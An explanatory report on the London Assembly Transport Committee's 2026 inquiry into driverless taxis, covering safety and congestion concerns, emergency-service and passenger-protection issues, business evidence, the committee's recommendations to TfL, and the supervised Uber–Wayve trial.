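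Only 6% of Londoners chose congestion as a main concern, so the inquiry and the public had different priorities on this issue. Residents notice one car at a time, but the effect on traffic appears only when thousands are running, so poll respondents can easily overlook a problem that transport planners would naturally worry about.

Thomas Ableman, formerly TfL's director of strategy and innovation, thought AVs could serve the Mayor's strategy under the right regulation, according to the transport professionals' institute CILT. He said London should first decide what it wanted from the technology, and doubted that robotaxis were the best use of it. Glenn Lyons, a professor of future mobility at the University of the West of England, agreed. Nick Reed, a consultant, described trials in Oslo in which small AVs link thinly populated suburbs to the public transport network. Outer London has many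 such suburbs, and the 80% target is hardest to meet there. The difficulty is the cost of the cars. A shuttle to a suburban station earns less than a trip across the centre, so a city would probably have to subsidise it.

Wolmar also points out that passengers who switch from a bus or train to a robotaxi would probably face a higher risk of a crash, however well it drives compared with other cars. This is a good reason not to judge the technology by its crashes per mile alone, though how much it matters depends on how many passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or train. His claim that the companies' safety evidence is "flimsy in the extreme" is much harder to defend, since researchers paid by insurers have also found large reductions.

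He also doubts the cars can work in London at all. Crowds cross the road outside Holborn station all day, and he expects a cautious car would never get through. While cycling, he overtook a test car that was stuck in a one-way street because it couldn't determine whether a car that was parking was in its way. One stuck car is weak evidence, but San Francisco's experience suggests he is right to ask what happens when pedestrians learn that the car always stops.

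### Emergency services and passengers in trouble

Neil Garratt, a Conservative member, asked the experts on 9 June how the cars would handle roadworks, emergency vehicles and sabotage. They stressed remote operation and wanted companies to be open about their safety data, as airlines are when investigators examine an accident. On 24 June witnesses called for clear procedures between operators and emergency crews.

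Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, told the London Assembly Transport Committee about the robotaxis' trouble with emergency vehicles and questioned the companies' safety claims. Wolmar mentions an incident involving ambulances in London but gives no details. In the foreword to the committee's report, *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), Russell writes of "disjointed interactions with emergency services". Blocked ambulances are a more serious concern in London than the small test fleet would suggest, because many streets are too narrow for an ambulance to pass a stopped car.

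The committee was also unconvinced by the plans to protect passengers during an assault, a medical emergency or coercion. Companies can watch the cabin and call for help, and have done so in California. But a passenger sitting beside her abuser may look calm on camera, and a remote worker is less likely than a driver to overhear a threat if the microphones are off. Turning the microphones on would protect some passengers but reduce everyone's privacy, and the inquiry did not settle which should take priority.

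### Business and technology groups

Business groups gave the most favourable written evidence outside the companies themselves. *BusinessLDN response to the London Assembly Transport Committee investigation* (Richardson, 2026) supported the services on behalf of many of the capital's large employers. The technology trade association techUK, several of whose members are preparing to launch, said in June that driverless services would be running in London during 2026 if TfL approved the pilot applications "now under consideration". Wright reports that nobody had submitted a formal application by mid-October, so techUK can only have meant informal talks.

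Specialists who addressed the committee on 9 June were less sure of the economic case. They thought the government's projections might be too optimistic and that American technology companies might collect most of the gains. The concern about American companies is weakened a little by Wayve being British, although Uber, which is American, has backed it with more than £1 billion.

### What the committee recommended

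The committee published its report on 12 October. Its main conclusion was that it had not yet heard enough evidence to be persuaded that London should welcome driverless passenger services. It did not call for a ban, and it left open the possibility that better evidence or a different kind of service would change the members' minds.

Most of the recommendations are about power and conditions. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reports that the committee wants the government to let TfL issue and withdraw permits, and set limits on fleet size, when the full regulations arrive in 2027. Until then, TfL should use its single chance to consent with great care. The committee asked it to write guidance that requires:

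- strict safety standards, given that Londoners want more reassurance about driverless cars than about ordinary ones
- clear plans for accessibility and for passengers in danger
- agreed procedures with the police and other emergency services
- comprehensive data sharing, including the number of miles the cars drive empty

It also asked TfL to seek a fair, funded transition for private hire drivers and to research how AVs could serve the city in the longer term.

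Counting empty miles is probably the most useful of these measures. It takes little work, because the companies already have the figures, and it would settle much of the argument between the operators and the cycling campaigners. California already requires companies to report empty miles.

Data sharing needs more care than the recommendation suggests. TfL could plan traffic from totals by street and hour. It doesn't need a list of individual trips, which would reveal where people live and whom they visit. The committee's criteria for consent cover road danger, congestion, accessibility, passenger safety and emergency services, but have no separate heading for privacy. Privacy also ranked low in the committee's poll, at 7%. The guidance should still cover it, because 73% of respondents don't trust the companies with their data, and a regulator can act on a concern even if people rank it eighth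 or ninth.

### Replies and events up to December

The companies had tried to win the city over before the report appeared. In its "Vision for London", published in September, Waymo said it was "ready to work with London to earn its consent". Wright thinks TfL can negotiate, perhaps over fleet numbers and areas, by making clear what it would need to see before agreeing. It is unclear whether anyone could enforce the resulting promises, because TfL loses its formal role once it has consented.

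The government had answered the committee's main request in June. Connick wrote that there were no plans to change the roles of TfL and the DVSA, but that the government would review the framework as services grew. In 2025, Keir Starmer's government was keen to have robotaxis running early, but Wright reports signs that Andy Burnham's government is uneasy about the pace and notes that Burnham favours handing powers to cities. Sadiq Khan, the Mayor, was seeking more powers over robotaxis by 1 November.

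Passengers can now ride in an AV in London, but with a driver. In August, TfL approved a one-year trial by Uber and Wayve of up to 15 cars. Russell responded in the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026) that the committee would not expect TfL to consent to fully driverless operation at that stage. The companies launched the service on 3 September, and Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, counted 12 cars. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the law requires a human driver because TfL licenses the cars as private hire vehicles. The permit that would allow operation without a driver had gone unused since May.

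Accounts differ on who caused the delay. Anonymous sources told the *Financial Times* that TfL had refused to write the guidance the companies needed. Kersley found a more complicated story involving infighting at TfL, limits in the technology and a Green power struggle at City Hall. TfL says it will publish guidance but had given no date when the committee reported. Companies have little reason to apply before they know what TfL will accept, so TfL could end that part of the stalemate on its own by publishing the guidance.

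On 3 December the London Assembly called on the Mayor and TfL to research a model led by public transport (*Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology*, 2026). The Uber and Wayve trial can't test that model because its cars take individual bookings, as any private hire car does. Testing the Oslo idea would mean running shared vehicles to a station in a borough such as Bexley or Havering, and counting how many passengers had switched from driving and how many from the bus.
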